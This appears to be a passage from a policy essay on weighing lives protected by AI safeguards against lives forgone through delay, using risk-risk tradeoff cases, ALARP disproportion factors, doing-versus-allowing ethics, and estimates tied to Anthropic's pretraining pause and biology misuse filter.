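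According to official figures that Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people in the United States by 1997 and killed 32 children. Netting the two figures gives a gain of 132 lives, so the airbags were worth having. The two-duty method would require carmakers both to fit the airbags and to leave them out, because the number of children killed was about a fifth of the number of people saved. The best answer was to design an airbag that could protect adults without killing children. Wiener calls such options "risk-superior" and considers searching for them more important than finding the right balance between two bad choices.

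For the same reason, he does not think it is enough for a measure to do more good than harm. Suppose a full hold on the AI model protects 100 lives but leads to 40 deaths, while supervised access protects 90 lives but leads to 10 deaths. The hold saves 60 lives overall, but supervised access saves 80. A regulator who looked only at lives protected would choose the hold. HSE's note discourages inspectors from accepting a less protective option because it is cheaper. That is sensible when the difference is money, but the less protective option may be the safer one when it leads to fewer deaths.

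Wiener's list of countervailing risks includes benefits that people lose when a regulator restricts something useful. One example is asbestos, which causes cancer but made very good car brake linings. If a ban leads to worse brakes and more deaths on the road, he would count those deaths against it. The asbestos example is closer to the AI case than HSE's drums are, but drivers already had asbestos brakes, while the patients would lose a medicine that might never exist. Wiener says that people have probably exaggerated some of the examples on his list.

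His argument supports netting but not a D of 10. When he includes money, he subtracts it at face value, which amounts to setting D at 1. He also objects to the common practice of using cautious assumptions about the target risk but ordinary ones about side effects. Suppose the best estimates are that a hold would save 30 lives and cause 60 deaths. If a cautious analyst raises the first figure to 100 and leaves the second alone, the hold appears to save a net 40 lives, when the best estimates give a net loss of 30.

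HSE, by contrast, expects operators to be precautionary when the risk is very uncertain and the worst case would be severe. That policy is easy to defend when too much caution only results in an unnecessary barrier. Wiener's objection is strongest when the caution itself leads to deaths, as it might with an AI model. A regulator would then need to be as careful to avoid too much caution as too little.

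Netting can introduce its own bias. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz criticize analysts of risk-risk trade-offs for counting the harmful side effects of regulation and neglecting the helpful ones. For instance, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Rascoff and Revesz want agencies to keep using risk-risk analysis but treat both kinds of side effect in the same way.

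The omission could easily change the result for an AI model. If L is 120 and B is 100, the hold fails under netting. But if the engineers also use the year to fix other faults, and this saves 50 people left out of the original estimate, B rises to 150. The hold then saves 30 lives overall, and the developer would have to pay up to £600 million for it. The developer has very little incentive to look for those 50 people, so a regulator who allows netting should also ask for a list of side benefits, and should not rely on the developer to write it.

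### Child seats on American flights

In the United States, a child under two can fly free on a parent's lap. The child would be safer in a safety seat, but if the government required one, most parents would have to buy another ticket. Some would drive instead, and driving is more dangerous than flying.

*Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children* (Newman, Johnston and Grossman, 2003) estimated how many deaths child safety seats would prevent on flights. Children under two boarded about 6.5 million flights a year. At the same risk as other passengers, about 1.8 of them would die each year. Only about 30 per cent of airline deaths occurred in crashes that anybody survived, so a seat could have made a difference to about 0.54 of those deaths. From car crashes and earlier studies of aircraft accidents, Newman and colleagues assumed that a child in a safety seat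 had half the risk of other passengers, and that a child without one had two and a half times the risk of a child in a seat. These assumptions gave an estimate of about 0.4 deaths prevented a year, or 4 in a decade. Other assumptions gave estimates from 0.05 to 1.6 a year.

Newman and colleagues then calculated what share of families would have to switch to driving for the extra road deaths to cancel out this benefit. It was 5.4 per cent in their main estimate, and usually between 5 and 10 per cent. If the families who switched were as likely to crash as average drivers, 1 per cent would be enough. They did not estimate how many families would switch.

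The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, estimated how many deaths it would prevent and cause by requiring safety seats for infants on planes. Its *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) lists three infants whom the seats would have saved in the previous 32 years, and none in the last 17. The agency therefore expected a requirement to save at most one infant every 10 to 15 years. The extra ticket would raise the price of a typical family's trip by 45 per cent. The FAA assumed that a third of families would drive instead on trips of under 500 miles, falling to 5 per cent on trips of 1,000 to 1,499 miles. Overall, about 14 per cent would switch, and over ten years they would drive an extra 6.4 billion miles. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, 72 more people would die.

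On the FAA's figures, B is 1 and L is 72. All three methods reject the requirement, even if we ignore ticket prices and keep D at 10. But with the same 14 per cent, Newman and colleagues' model gives only about 2.6 extra deaths for each infant saved. If we again ignore ticket prices, netting still rejects the seats, the sacrifice method now requires them, and the two-duty method requires both the seats and the right to fly without them.

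Both calculations use the same number of families who switch, so the difference between 72 and 2.6 comes from other assumptions. The FAA expects fewer saved infants, longer drives and a higher death rate per mile than Newman and colleagues, who also subtract the deaths that families avoid by not flying. None of these choices is obviously unreasonable, yet together they change the ratio by a factor of almost 30.

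The evidence for the number of infants saved is fairly good because investigators examine every serious airline accident, although three deaths are too few to predict the next decade with confidence. The risk of driving is also well documented. The evidence is weakest for the share of families who would drive, because nobody had observed families who faced such a rule. The FAA based its estimate on existing travel habits and on studies showing that air passengers are sensitive to price, but acknowledged that the precise effect on the choice between planes and cars was "not well established". The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, thought an earlier FAA estimate was too high, and the American Academy of Pediatrics said no data supported it.

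The FAA argued that the requirement would fail even if its estimate of road deaths were five times too high. This is true on the FAA's own figures, since L would still be more than 14. But if the road deaths in Newman and colleagues' figures were divided by five, the seats would prevent more deaths than they caused.

The proposal would probably fail on cost anyway. Newman and colleagues estimate that, at $200 a trip, it would cost about $1.3 billion for each death prevented, even if no family switched to driving. That is several hundred times the official British value of v, so a D of 10 would not justify the proposal. They also mention a much better option, which is for airlines to let parents put a safety seat in an empty seat without buying a ticket. This would protect some infants without giving any family a reason to drive.

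### Electricity in Japan after Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines whether people died because the resulting rise in electricity prices led them to use less heating.

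An earlier version of *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021) found that the shutdown raised electricity prices, higher prices reduced consumption, and lower consumption was followed by more deaths in very cold weather. It could treat the price rise as a natural experiment because the rise came from the shutdown and not from any change in people's health. It concluded that more people had died from the higher prices than from the accident itself. The abstract of the revised 2021 version leaves out that comparison.

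This evidence is stronger than the FAA's in one important respect, because it uses actual deaths and observed behaviour. But nobody can identify which people died because of the price of electricity, so the number of deaths attributed to it depends on a statistical estimate of how many people would have died in the same weather at the old price. That number would be wrong if something else that changed after the disaster made people more vulnerable to cold.

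Two other studies examined hot weather, with conflicting results. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions and periods with different government targets for saving electricity. Deaths rose where the targets were higher, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017) used data from 2008 to 2012 to compare the relationship between temperature and deaths before and after the earthquake. In the 15 prefectures that cut their electricity use most, heat-related deaths fell by 5 to 9 per cent. There was little change elsewhere, and in Tokyo the size of the daily cut made no significant difference.

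Neither result directly contradicts the finding about cold, but Kim and colleagues show that using less electricity does not always lead to more deaths, perhaps because people found other ways to protect themselves. He and Tanaka also attribute most of the reduction in electricity use to influences other than money, so it is harder to blame prices for everything that followed. The earthquake had also damaged several power stations, so there would have been some shortage even if the government had kept every working reactor running. The shutdown probably caused deaths, but how many is much less certain.

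Even a perfect count of the deaths that resulted from the shutdown would give only the lives forgone, which is one side of the comparison. The other side is the lives protected, B, which is the number of deaths the remaining reactors would probably have caused if they had kept running. B depends mostly on the chance of a second accident. It excludes the people who died in the 2011 accident, because the shutdown came too late to save them.

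How likely a second accident must have been to justify the shutdown depends on the method. Suppose, for illustration, that the shutdown led to 1,000 deaths and that a second accident would also have killed 1,000 people. If we ignore the money, netting can never justify the shutdown, because even a certain second accident would only make the two sides equal. With D at 10, the sacrifice method requires the shutdown if the chance of a second accident was at least 1 in 10. Under the two-duty method, the duties would contradict each other at any chance of 1 in 10 or higher. If the chance was 1 in 100, the reactors would have kept running under all three methods.

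Deaths caused by higher electricity prices may also be double counted. Wiener separates the direct side effects of a safety measure from deaths that happen because the measure makes people poorer. He regards deaths of the second kind as another way to express the measure's cost. If a regulator includes households' higher electricity bills in C and then counts every death connected with those bills in L, it may count part of the same loss twice. Harm to patients who wait for a medicine is less likely to be double counted, because the delay could harm them even if the hold cost nobody any money.

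The Japanese government could have prevented some of the deaths there by paying for old people's heating, and American airlines could have prevented some by giving infants free seats. A developer that cites 400 deaths as a reason against a safeguard should likewise have to show what it would cost to prevent them while keeping the safeguard. If £30 million of supervised access would save 360 of the patients, those 360 should be removed from L and the £30 million added to C. The hold would then cost £80 million and still save 60 lives overall, so under netting the developer would have to pay for it.

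## Reasons for weighting the scale towards safety

With a disproportion factor (D) of 10, a developer may have to accept a hold that prevents 100 deaths but leads to 400 others. Anyone who defends that result has to explain why a death from AI should weigh more than a death from cancer. In its 2001 framework, HSE asks for "a transparent bias on the side of health and safety" and expects the regulator to justify the size of that bias in each case.

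In a factory, a bias towards safety needs little defence, because setting D too high only wastes money. Most of the reasons for a D above 1 make good sense when a safeguard's only downside is the money spent on it, but fewer of them apply when the safeguard also leads to deaths.

### A margin for error

Jones-Lee and Aven (2011), in *ALARP*, try to resolve the conflict between ordinary cost-benefit analysis and ALARP that the £80,000 blast barrier illustrates. One way is to treat D as a correction for errors in the estimate of lives protected (B). Suppose engineers think a measure could prevent 1, 10 or 100 deaths, each equally likely. The middle figure is 10, but the average is 37. If they report 10, a D of 3.7 gives the same answer as a cost-benefit analysis that uses the average.

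D can also stand in for harm that the analysis leaves out. NERA Economic Consulting's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009) finds that the J-value, a method for deciding how much to spend on safety, does not offer a way forward. It also describes the recurring problem of how to appraise accidents that seem to justify spending far more than the expected reduction in human costs, and suggests looking more closely at public expenditure and other costs. Counting those costs in the benefit of preventing an accident leaves less for D to correct.

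Others object to relying on averages. Langdalen (2020), in *Contributions to risk management*, explains that averages work well for a company with many small projects, because good and bad luck largely cancel out, but less well for a single project that could end in disaster. Averages also do not show how much the analyst knows. Langdalen's example is a rule that an offshore drilling rig must be able to evacuate everyone by lifeboat even if the boats at one station are lost. On this view, the rule stands even if the extra boats have an expected net cost of 5 million kroner.

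These arguments assume that B is uncertain and that the cost of the boats or the barrier is fairly well known. In the AI case, the number of lives forgone (L) is also uncertain. If L could also be 1, 10 or 100, its average is 37 as well, and the two corrections cancel out. If L could only be 5, 10 or 20, its average is about 12, and a factor of about 3 in favour of safety remains. But estimates of how many people an undiscovered medicine would save are much less certain than that. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, treats both the sacrifice and the safety benefit as uncertain, and recommends testing how far the answer depends on each.

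Langdalen's point about single disasters partly holds. Errors in estimating L may average out over many medicines, but they can't for extinction, which could happen only once. This is a reason to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but not to every death a misuse filter might prevent.

Langdalen also describes a procedure, proposed by Aven, that doesn't need a fixed D. The company adopts a measure if a rough check shows that it is cheap or, failing that, if a cost-benefit analysis favours it. If the analysis doesn't favour it, the company still has to consider other matters, such as whether the measure would make the activity easier to manage. A misuse filter that barely affects hospitals could pass the rough check, but a year's hold that might lead to 400 deaths could not, even if it cost the company nothing, because the deaths also count against it.

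If engineers have already chosen a pessimistic figure for B, applying a D of 10 corrects for the same uncertainty twice. Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Selvik (2020) warn in *On the importance of systems thinking when using the ALARP principle* that analysts who judge each measure in isolation can give uncertainty the wrong weight and miss some of the costs and benefits.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

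Most people think it is worse to push someone under water than to leave a stranger to drown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several attempts to explain why. In Philippa Foot's account, someone does harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would have stopped. They only allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped it.

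Foot connected this difference with rights. Negative rights protect people from interference, while positive rights entitle them to help, and overriding a negative right usually takes more justification. Warren Quinn argued that if others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would not really belong to you.

A developer whose model kills people would violate their negative rights, while a developer that waits would only withhold help from patients. Unlike the margin for error, this argument concerns lives directly, so it could justify a D above 1 even when lives are at stake on both sides.

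Critics doubt that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to do the same, but finds the boy already drowning and lets him die. Their behaviour seems equally bad. Quinn replied that the distinction affects how much justification an act needs, not how much blame someone deserves for acting without it.

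Even if Quinn is right, the distinction does not supply a value for D. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* uses a classic case in which you can save five drowning people only by driving over someone who has fallen in the road. Driving over that person seems wrong, which implies that D is above 5. Yet many people think a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, which implies that D is below 5. Frances Kamm adds that the bystander must not turn the trolley if there are five people on each track, which implies that D is above 1. Each of these judgements may have a good explanation, but a regulator cannot derive a single value for D from them.

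These examples also involve a known victim and near-certain death, whereas most safeguards remove a small risk from many people. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that giving extra weight to doing harm leads to paralysis, because almost anything we do could contribute to unforeseeable deaths in the distant future. Charlotte Unruh replies that the extra weight depends on whether an act changes anyone's risk as judged beforehand. Her reply would not exempt a developer from the extra weight if its testers had already found that its model could help someone make a virus.

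The developer also cannot simply offset that harm with future cures. One response to the paralysis argument is that our actions are as likely to have unforeseeable benefits as unforeseeable harms. Mogensen and MacAskill answer that doing good lacks the special moral weight of doing harm, as Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) report in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*.

#### A regulator that forbids a rescue

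Some legal scholars think the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not apply to governments. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule imagine that every execution deters 18 murders, and argue that a state without the death penalty would be as causally involved in those murders as in an execution. By the same reasoning, a regulator that orders a hold would be as responsible for the cancer deaths as for any other deaths it brings about. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* rejects this argument because the distinction depends on what the state does to people, not on how much it does. The state has a special duty to help its citizens, but also a special duty not to harm them, so the relative weight of the two duties stays the same.

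A hold is a harder case than the absence of a death penalty, because the regulator stops somebody else from helping. Suppose a lifeboat crew could save two people from a sinking yacht, but would have a 1-in-2 chance of killing a swimmer on the way. If the harbour master forbids the launch, the decision prevents half a death on average and leads to two deaths, the same ratio as 100 to 400.

The harbour master has prevented others from rescuing the people on the yacht. Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, puts such acts in a category of their own. He argues that preventing a rescue is a way of doing harm and infringes a negative right, yet is morally on a par with letting someone die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is worse than letting die if the person who interferes does not own the resources the victim needs.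 This condition applies to both the harbour master, who does not own the lifeboat, and the regulator, who does not own the AI model.

But if the harbour master permits the launch and the boat hits the swimmer, he has only allowed a death that the crew caused. From his position, the distinction between causing and allowing a death seems to favour the rescue. His best defence for forbidding the launch is that he was enforcing a duty the crew already had. If the crew may not endanger the swimmer at those odds, the people on the yacht had no right to be rescued that way.

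This defence can justify a D above 1 for a regulator, but only if the developer would be doing harm by releasing the model. In the opening drug-design case, an amateur makes the virus, and the company only supplies a tool. The company may still be seriously at fault, but it is not in the same position as the crew that hits the swimmer. If an AI system caused the deaths without any human misusing it, the company's position would be closer to the crew's. Fiona Woollard thinks the way the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

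#### A patient who loses an existing drug

Suppose instead that hospitals already use the model to design a drug for each patient, and a regulator suspends their access. Patients who were recovering will die without the next dose.

Jeff McMahan's work on removing protection helps with this case. In one of his examples, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy takes it away. McMahan counts this as killing. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of his income to a poor village by mistake, and cancels the payment. McMahan says this man only allows the villagers to die. He thinks that removing protection counts as allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself and it either needs more from you or has not yet begun to work.

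By this standard, a company that stops supplying its own drug allows patients to die, while a regulator that cuts off the supply does harm, because the regulator did not provide the drug. So there is little reason to set D above 1 when a safeguard takes away a treatment patients already depend on. The case for giving safety extra weight is stronger when the medicine does not exist yet, because the regulator is not removing any protection patients have.

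Part of this difference may come from how people describe the choice. In an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that 72 per cent of respondents preferred a plan certain to save 200 of them to a gamble with the same average result. When the same plan was described as one under which 400 would die, only 22 per cent preferred it. Calling the cancer deaths a lost benefit and the outbreak deaths a harm could have a similar effect. Kamm replies that the distinction does not rest on such descriptions. It still seems wrong to drive over one healthy person to get five others to hospital for an antivenom, even though all six would lose their lives in the same sense.

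### People who never agreed to the risk

HSE acknowledges that even when society tolerates a risk for its benefits, not everyone would agree to take it or have it imposed on them. A good average result for society does little to justify the risk to people who face it without sharing in the gains.

The values of D that HSE gave at the Sizewell B inquiry fit this argument only loosely, and seem to depend more on the level of risk than on consent. If consent mattered most, the public should always get a higher factor than workers, who are paid and can resign. But the factor for low public risks was only 2, while workers could get up to 3.

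The sick have not consented to a delay either. If both groups had a veto, the developer could neither release the model nor hold it back, the same contradiction that arises from a duty in each direction. One group's refusal has to take priority. Quinn would give priority to people who refuse to be harmed, but Frances Howard-Snyder objects that his argument does not identify anything special about negative rights. Woollard tries to do so by arguing that our bodies belong to us only if others may not impose harm on them and we do not always have to use them to help others. Either way, the argument from consent depends on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so a regulator who raised D once for consent and again for that distinction would count much the same reason twice.

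Consent supports even less extra weight when the same people face both dangers. Suppose a hold removes a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction but leads to 500 deaths among eight billion people. Someone who doesn't know whether they will need the medicine would choose the hold, because it removes a 1-in-a-million chance of death and adds only a 1-in-16-million chance. If the hold prevented only ten deaths and still led to 500, they would choose the release. In both cases they would want whichever option saves more lives, so D would be 1.

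Real people know more about their prospects. A cancer patient may gain a lot from the release, while a healthy person in a country that will not get the medicine faces only the risk. This is a reason to give some extra weight to the healthy person's life, or to make sure that their country gets the medicine.

### The company's interest in a high estimate

The company that has to pay for a safeguard often estimates its cost, and a higher estimate makes the company more likely to avoid the safeguard. ONR tells inspectors to make sure costs are not "over-inflated". If a reactor has to close for maintenance anyway and a safety measure makes the closure longer, the operator may count only the extra time as a cost. HSE excludes the additional cost of a "deluxe" measure when a standard one would work just as well.

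A high D offers some protection against exaggerated costs. If every company claimed twice its true costs, a D of 2 would correct for it. But the regulator does not know how much a particular company has exaggerated, and the same D penalises honest companies. D may also be too low to correct the exaggeration. An operator that counts a whole 33-day closure as the cost of a safety measure, when the measure added only three days, has multiplied the cost by 11. A company that knows D is 10 also has more reason to exaggerate.

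The burden of proof from *Edwards* deals with this problem better. ONR also reads "sacrifice" narrowly, so the operator of one nuclear site cannot cite spending required at a neighbouring site. But if a public body has produced its own estimate of L, the developer's interest is no longer a reason to discount that estimate.

Regulators also have their own interests. The public is more likely to blame them for an outbreak they could have prevented than for a medicine that went undiscovered because of safeguards. The estimate of B should therefore be as independent as the estimate of L.

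### Launching now or waiting for evidence

Extinction is permanent, but a government can lift a hold on AI a year later. When a decision can't be reversed, it can be worth waiting to learn more. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

Suppose an advanced AI system would save a million lives this year and another million next year, but launching it carries a one-off 1 in 5,000 chance of causing extinction (the transition risk). With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths. A year of research would show for certain whether the system is dangerous. These numbers are only an illustration, and the table leaves out everything after the second year.

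| Decision | Lives saved by the system | Expected deaths from the launch | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 2 million | 1.6 million | +0.4 million |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then launch | 1 million | 1.6 million | −0.6 million |
| Wait a year, then launch only if safe | 1 million | 0 | +1 million |

If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching now would be better. Waiting a year for the research is better than launching now by 0.6 million lives. All of this gain comes from what the researchers learn. If they learned nothing, waiting and then launching would be a million lives worse than launching now. If they sometimes missed a dangerous system but never raised a false alarm, they would have to detect at least 63 per cent of dangerous systems for waiting to be as good as launching now.

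In this example, the hold protects 1.6 million lives and forgoes one million, so B exceeds L without a D above 1. A careful estimate of B already includes the value of what people will learn during the hold, so raising D to allow for option value would count that value twice.

Option value can also favour a limited release. Researchers might learn more from supervised use in a few hospitals than from another year in the laboratory, and that use would save some patients in the meantime. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Irreversibility is therefore a much better argument against publishing a model for download than against giving hospitals access to one that the company hosts.

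Deaths during the delay are irreversible too. In the example, the system might have saved a million people who die in the first year, and lifting the hold helps only those still alive. Deaths from an outbreak that kills 100,000 people are permanent in the same way. Extinction is different because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake and later generations would never exist. A hold could also become permanent if governments never lifted it.

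### One factor for money and another for lives

A high D is still defensible when a developer objects only to the cost of a safeguard. If the developer can show that patients will die because of the safeguard, its objection is much stronger, and the same D should not apply.

The best remaining reason for a factor above 1 between lives is that people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped. This reason is most convincing when the AI system itself would do the harm, the people at risk could not benefit, and no patient already depends on the system. A further margin is reasonable if the estimate of B is more likely to be far too low than the estimate of L. The developer's interest supports only a burden of proof. Uncertainty in general, the permanence of death and the lack of consent apply to patients as well as to the people the safeguard protects.

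A regulator could therefore use two factors, multiplying B by a small one before subtracting L, and applying the usual D only when comparing the result with money. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor for lives is 2, though none of these arguments establishes that figure. A hold that protects 100 people and leads to 120 deaths would count as saving 80, and at a v of £2 million and a D of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £1.6 billion on it. A hold that protects 100 and leads to 400 deaths would fail even if it cost nothing.

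## Estimating the lives and science lost to an AI safeguard

A developer that cites 400 deaths as a reason to refuse a safeguard has to explain how it got that number. People who oppose slowing AI down often start from a much larger one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. If he is right, a day's delay might seem to cause 170,000 deaths and a year's delay 62 million.

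Those figures are an upper bound, because the 170,000 deaths a day include people who die in car crashes, in wars and at age 100. A one-day delay would lead to that many deaths only if AI were certain to end death from every cause in every country, and the safeguard pushed all of this back by a full day. Even in Bostrom's model, where medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, some people still die.

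### Turning the ceiling into an estimate

A usable estimate of lives forgone (L) multiplies four numbers:

L = N × s × t × p

N is the number of deaths a day, about 170,000, and s is the share of them that advanced AI would eventually prevent, which should exclude deaths that other medical progress would prevent anyway. t is the number of days by which the safeguard actually delays this, and p is the probability that the benefits arrive at all. Estimates of p should account for the risks that AI might be less useful in medicine than people hope, or that its launch might go so badly that it kills the people it would have saved.

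This method also works if the benefits arrive gradually. Suppose AI medicine would prevent 1,000 deaths a day after one year, 5,000 after five years and 8,500 from the tenth year on. If a safeguard delays all of this by three days, medicine on any later date will be as advanced as it would have been three days earlier without the safeguard. Over the first five years, the loss is about 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 deaths. Over a longer period, it settles at 3 × 8,500 = 25,500. Because L depends on the period chosen, a regulator should use the same period to estimate the lives protected (B).

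Preventing a death postpones it, since someone cured of cancer at 60 will die of something else later. The formula counts a 90-year-old who gains a year the same as a child who gains eighty.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The delay gives Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American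 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A six-week delay to one training run does not postpone everything AI might do by six weeks, so multiplying 42 days by 170,000 deaths a day, which gives 7.1 million, overstates the lives lost. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland and his colleagues think the true figure is slightly higher.

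If t is two to three days, the ceiling falls to between 340,000 and 510,000 deaths. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 5 per cent of deaths, L is 17,000 to 25,500. If the benefits also have only an even chance of arriving, L is 8,500 to 12,750, which is several hundred times smaller than 7.1 million.

The two to three days are a proxy, because Lifland's figure is for dangerous capabilities, not cures. The true t could be shorter if new medicines are already waiting for clinical trials, since a slightly later AI model may not delay any of them. It could be longer for anything that depends on this particular model. For example, a hospital that planned to use it may have to wait the full six weeks.

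#### The same clock for both sides

A short postponement also adds little safety. If dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, governments and other companies get only two or three more days to prepare. An estimate has to use the same delay for the lives and cures lost as for the worldwide preparation gained, whether that delay is three days or six weeks.

Anthropic's own engineers are an exception, because they do get six weeks to work on security and alignment. With eight billion people alive, that work would only have to cut the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million to save roughly 25,500 lives on average, which equals the number of lives lost to the delay at the top of the 5 per cent estimate.

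For the rest of the world, the length of a delay does not affect whether it is worthwhile, as long as preparation keeps reducing the risk at the same rate. The lives protected and the lives lost both grow in proportion to the number of days. Suppose the transition risk of extinction is 5 per cent, and a year of extra preparation would reduce it to 4.5 per cent. Each extra day then protects about 110,000 people on average. If 5 per cent of deaths are preventable, each day also forgoes 8,500 lives, so waiting is worthwhile, but it would not be if all 170,000 daily deaths were preventable. If the transition risk were 0.1 per cent and fell by the same tenth in a year, each day would protect only about 2,200 people, and waiting would not be worthwhile even if only 5 per cent of deaths were preventable.

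### How fast AI could lower the death rate

The share of deaths that AI would prevent, s, is the hardest number to defend because it depends on medicines that nobody has made yet. Governments count deaths, and forecasters can at least model a delay.

Amodei has given one of the most hopeful forecasts. In 2024 he predicted that AI could soon compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and might cut cancer mortality by 95 per cent, according to Emma Pierson's essay for The Atlantic, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026). Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, according to *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the AI industry. A 95 per cent cut would prevent about 26,000 deaths a day, or 15 per cent of deaths from all causes. So if Amodei is right about cancer alone, a share of 5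 per cent is too low by a factor of three, and a postponement of two to three days would lose 52,000 to 78,000 lives. However, these figures rest on a forecast by someone who sells the technology.

The laboratory evidence is encouraging. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an experiment with Mythos 5.1, the less restricted of the two models it introduces, both released around the start of September 2026. Anthropic gave the model open-source design tools and had it design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body. Two outside organisations tested the designs across 12 targets, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. On three targets the model's binders attached ten times as strongly as the best entries in public design competitions, although one competitor did about as well on a Nipah virus protein by aiming at a different part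 of it. Mythos 5.1 also made seven biology programs run up to 2.5 times faster, finishing in days work that would normally take a team of engineers weeks.

These results are good evidence that AI can speed up research, but weaker evidence about deaths. Designing a binder is the first step towards many medicines. Suppose a medicine takes ten years to reach patients, two for design and eight for testing, trials and manufacture. If AI cuts the design stage to a month, patients get the medicine almost two years sooner. A later AI that designed it in an afternoon would save only one more month. After that, better AI helps only if it shortens the other eight years or produces medicines that fail less often.

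A trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, so it can show that a very good drug works sooner than it could for a mediocre one. But no drug-design tool can show in a week whether a drug causes harm after five years.

Pierson, a professor of AI who once hoped to use it to detect cancer, doubts that a cure is close. AI is strongest where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, as in chess, mathematics and programming, but data about cancer are finite and come from experiments and trials on living people. She adds that most experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had not yet transformed drug development when she wrote in June.

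She also thinks researchers have barely begun to use the AI they already have. This affects L, because if laboratories have years of work to do with existing models, a short delay to the next one loses less than it would if they were waiting for it. It also means existing models could now save some of the lives people expect a future model to save, if hospitals and laboratories used them better.

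*We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) calls predictions that AI will cure all diseases overblown and oversimplified. In August, The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* reported similar doubts among scientists.

#### A concession from Bostrom

Bostrom's view carries particular weight here because he argues for launching superintelligence fairly soon. He still thinks systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly. Many medical innovations need long clinical trials, and then more time to reach enough of the world to have much effect. Since most people die of ageing and other medical problems, he does not expect these systems' other benefits to make up for this delay. If death rates change suddenly around that time, he thinks they are more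 likely to rise, perhaps because of new bioweapons or a major war.

He expects superintelligence to transform medicine, so his case for urgency depends on future systems rather than the ones companies sell now. A developer therefore cannot use the figure of 170,000 to object to a hold on a current model unless the hold would also delay those future systems.

Poor access to medicine also limits how many lives AI could save. Malaria still kills roughly 600,000 people a year, although doctors have medicines that cure it. An AI-designed cancer drug might be just as slow to reach patients in poor countries, and s has to reflect only the patients who get the drug. If AI would prevent only 1 per cent of deaths within the period a regulator considers, Anthropic's delay would result in 3,400 to 5,100 more deaths.

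### What different safeguards give up

A single value of L for "AI safety" would be useless, because some safeguards block one use of one model and others delay AI as a whole.

#### Filters and vetted users

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a misuse filter that blocked almost all biology questions. The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each request. When it detects a restricted topic, an older and weaker model, Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the filter this broad because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere.

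Users complained about the filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered it and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Pierson objected that the blocks made Fable 5 far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors.

In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and cut the number of biology requests it diverts by about 85 per cent. L may not have fallen by as much, because many of the requests no longer diverted come from people asking about symptoms or test results, or learning biology. The requests still diverted include molecular design, virology and toxicology, and Anthropic says the model is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. If most of the lives depend on new medicines, most of L could remain.

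However, a researcher who triggers the filter still gets an answer from Opus 5, so the loss is the difference between the two models, which may be small for reading papers and large for designing a protein. Blocking nearly all of biology also let everyone else start using the filtered model sooner. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months until a better filter was ready.

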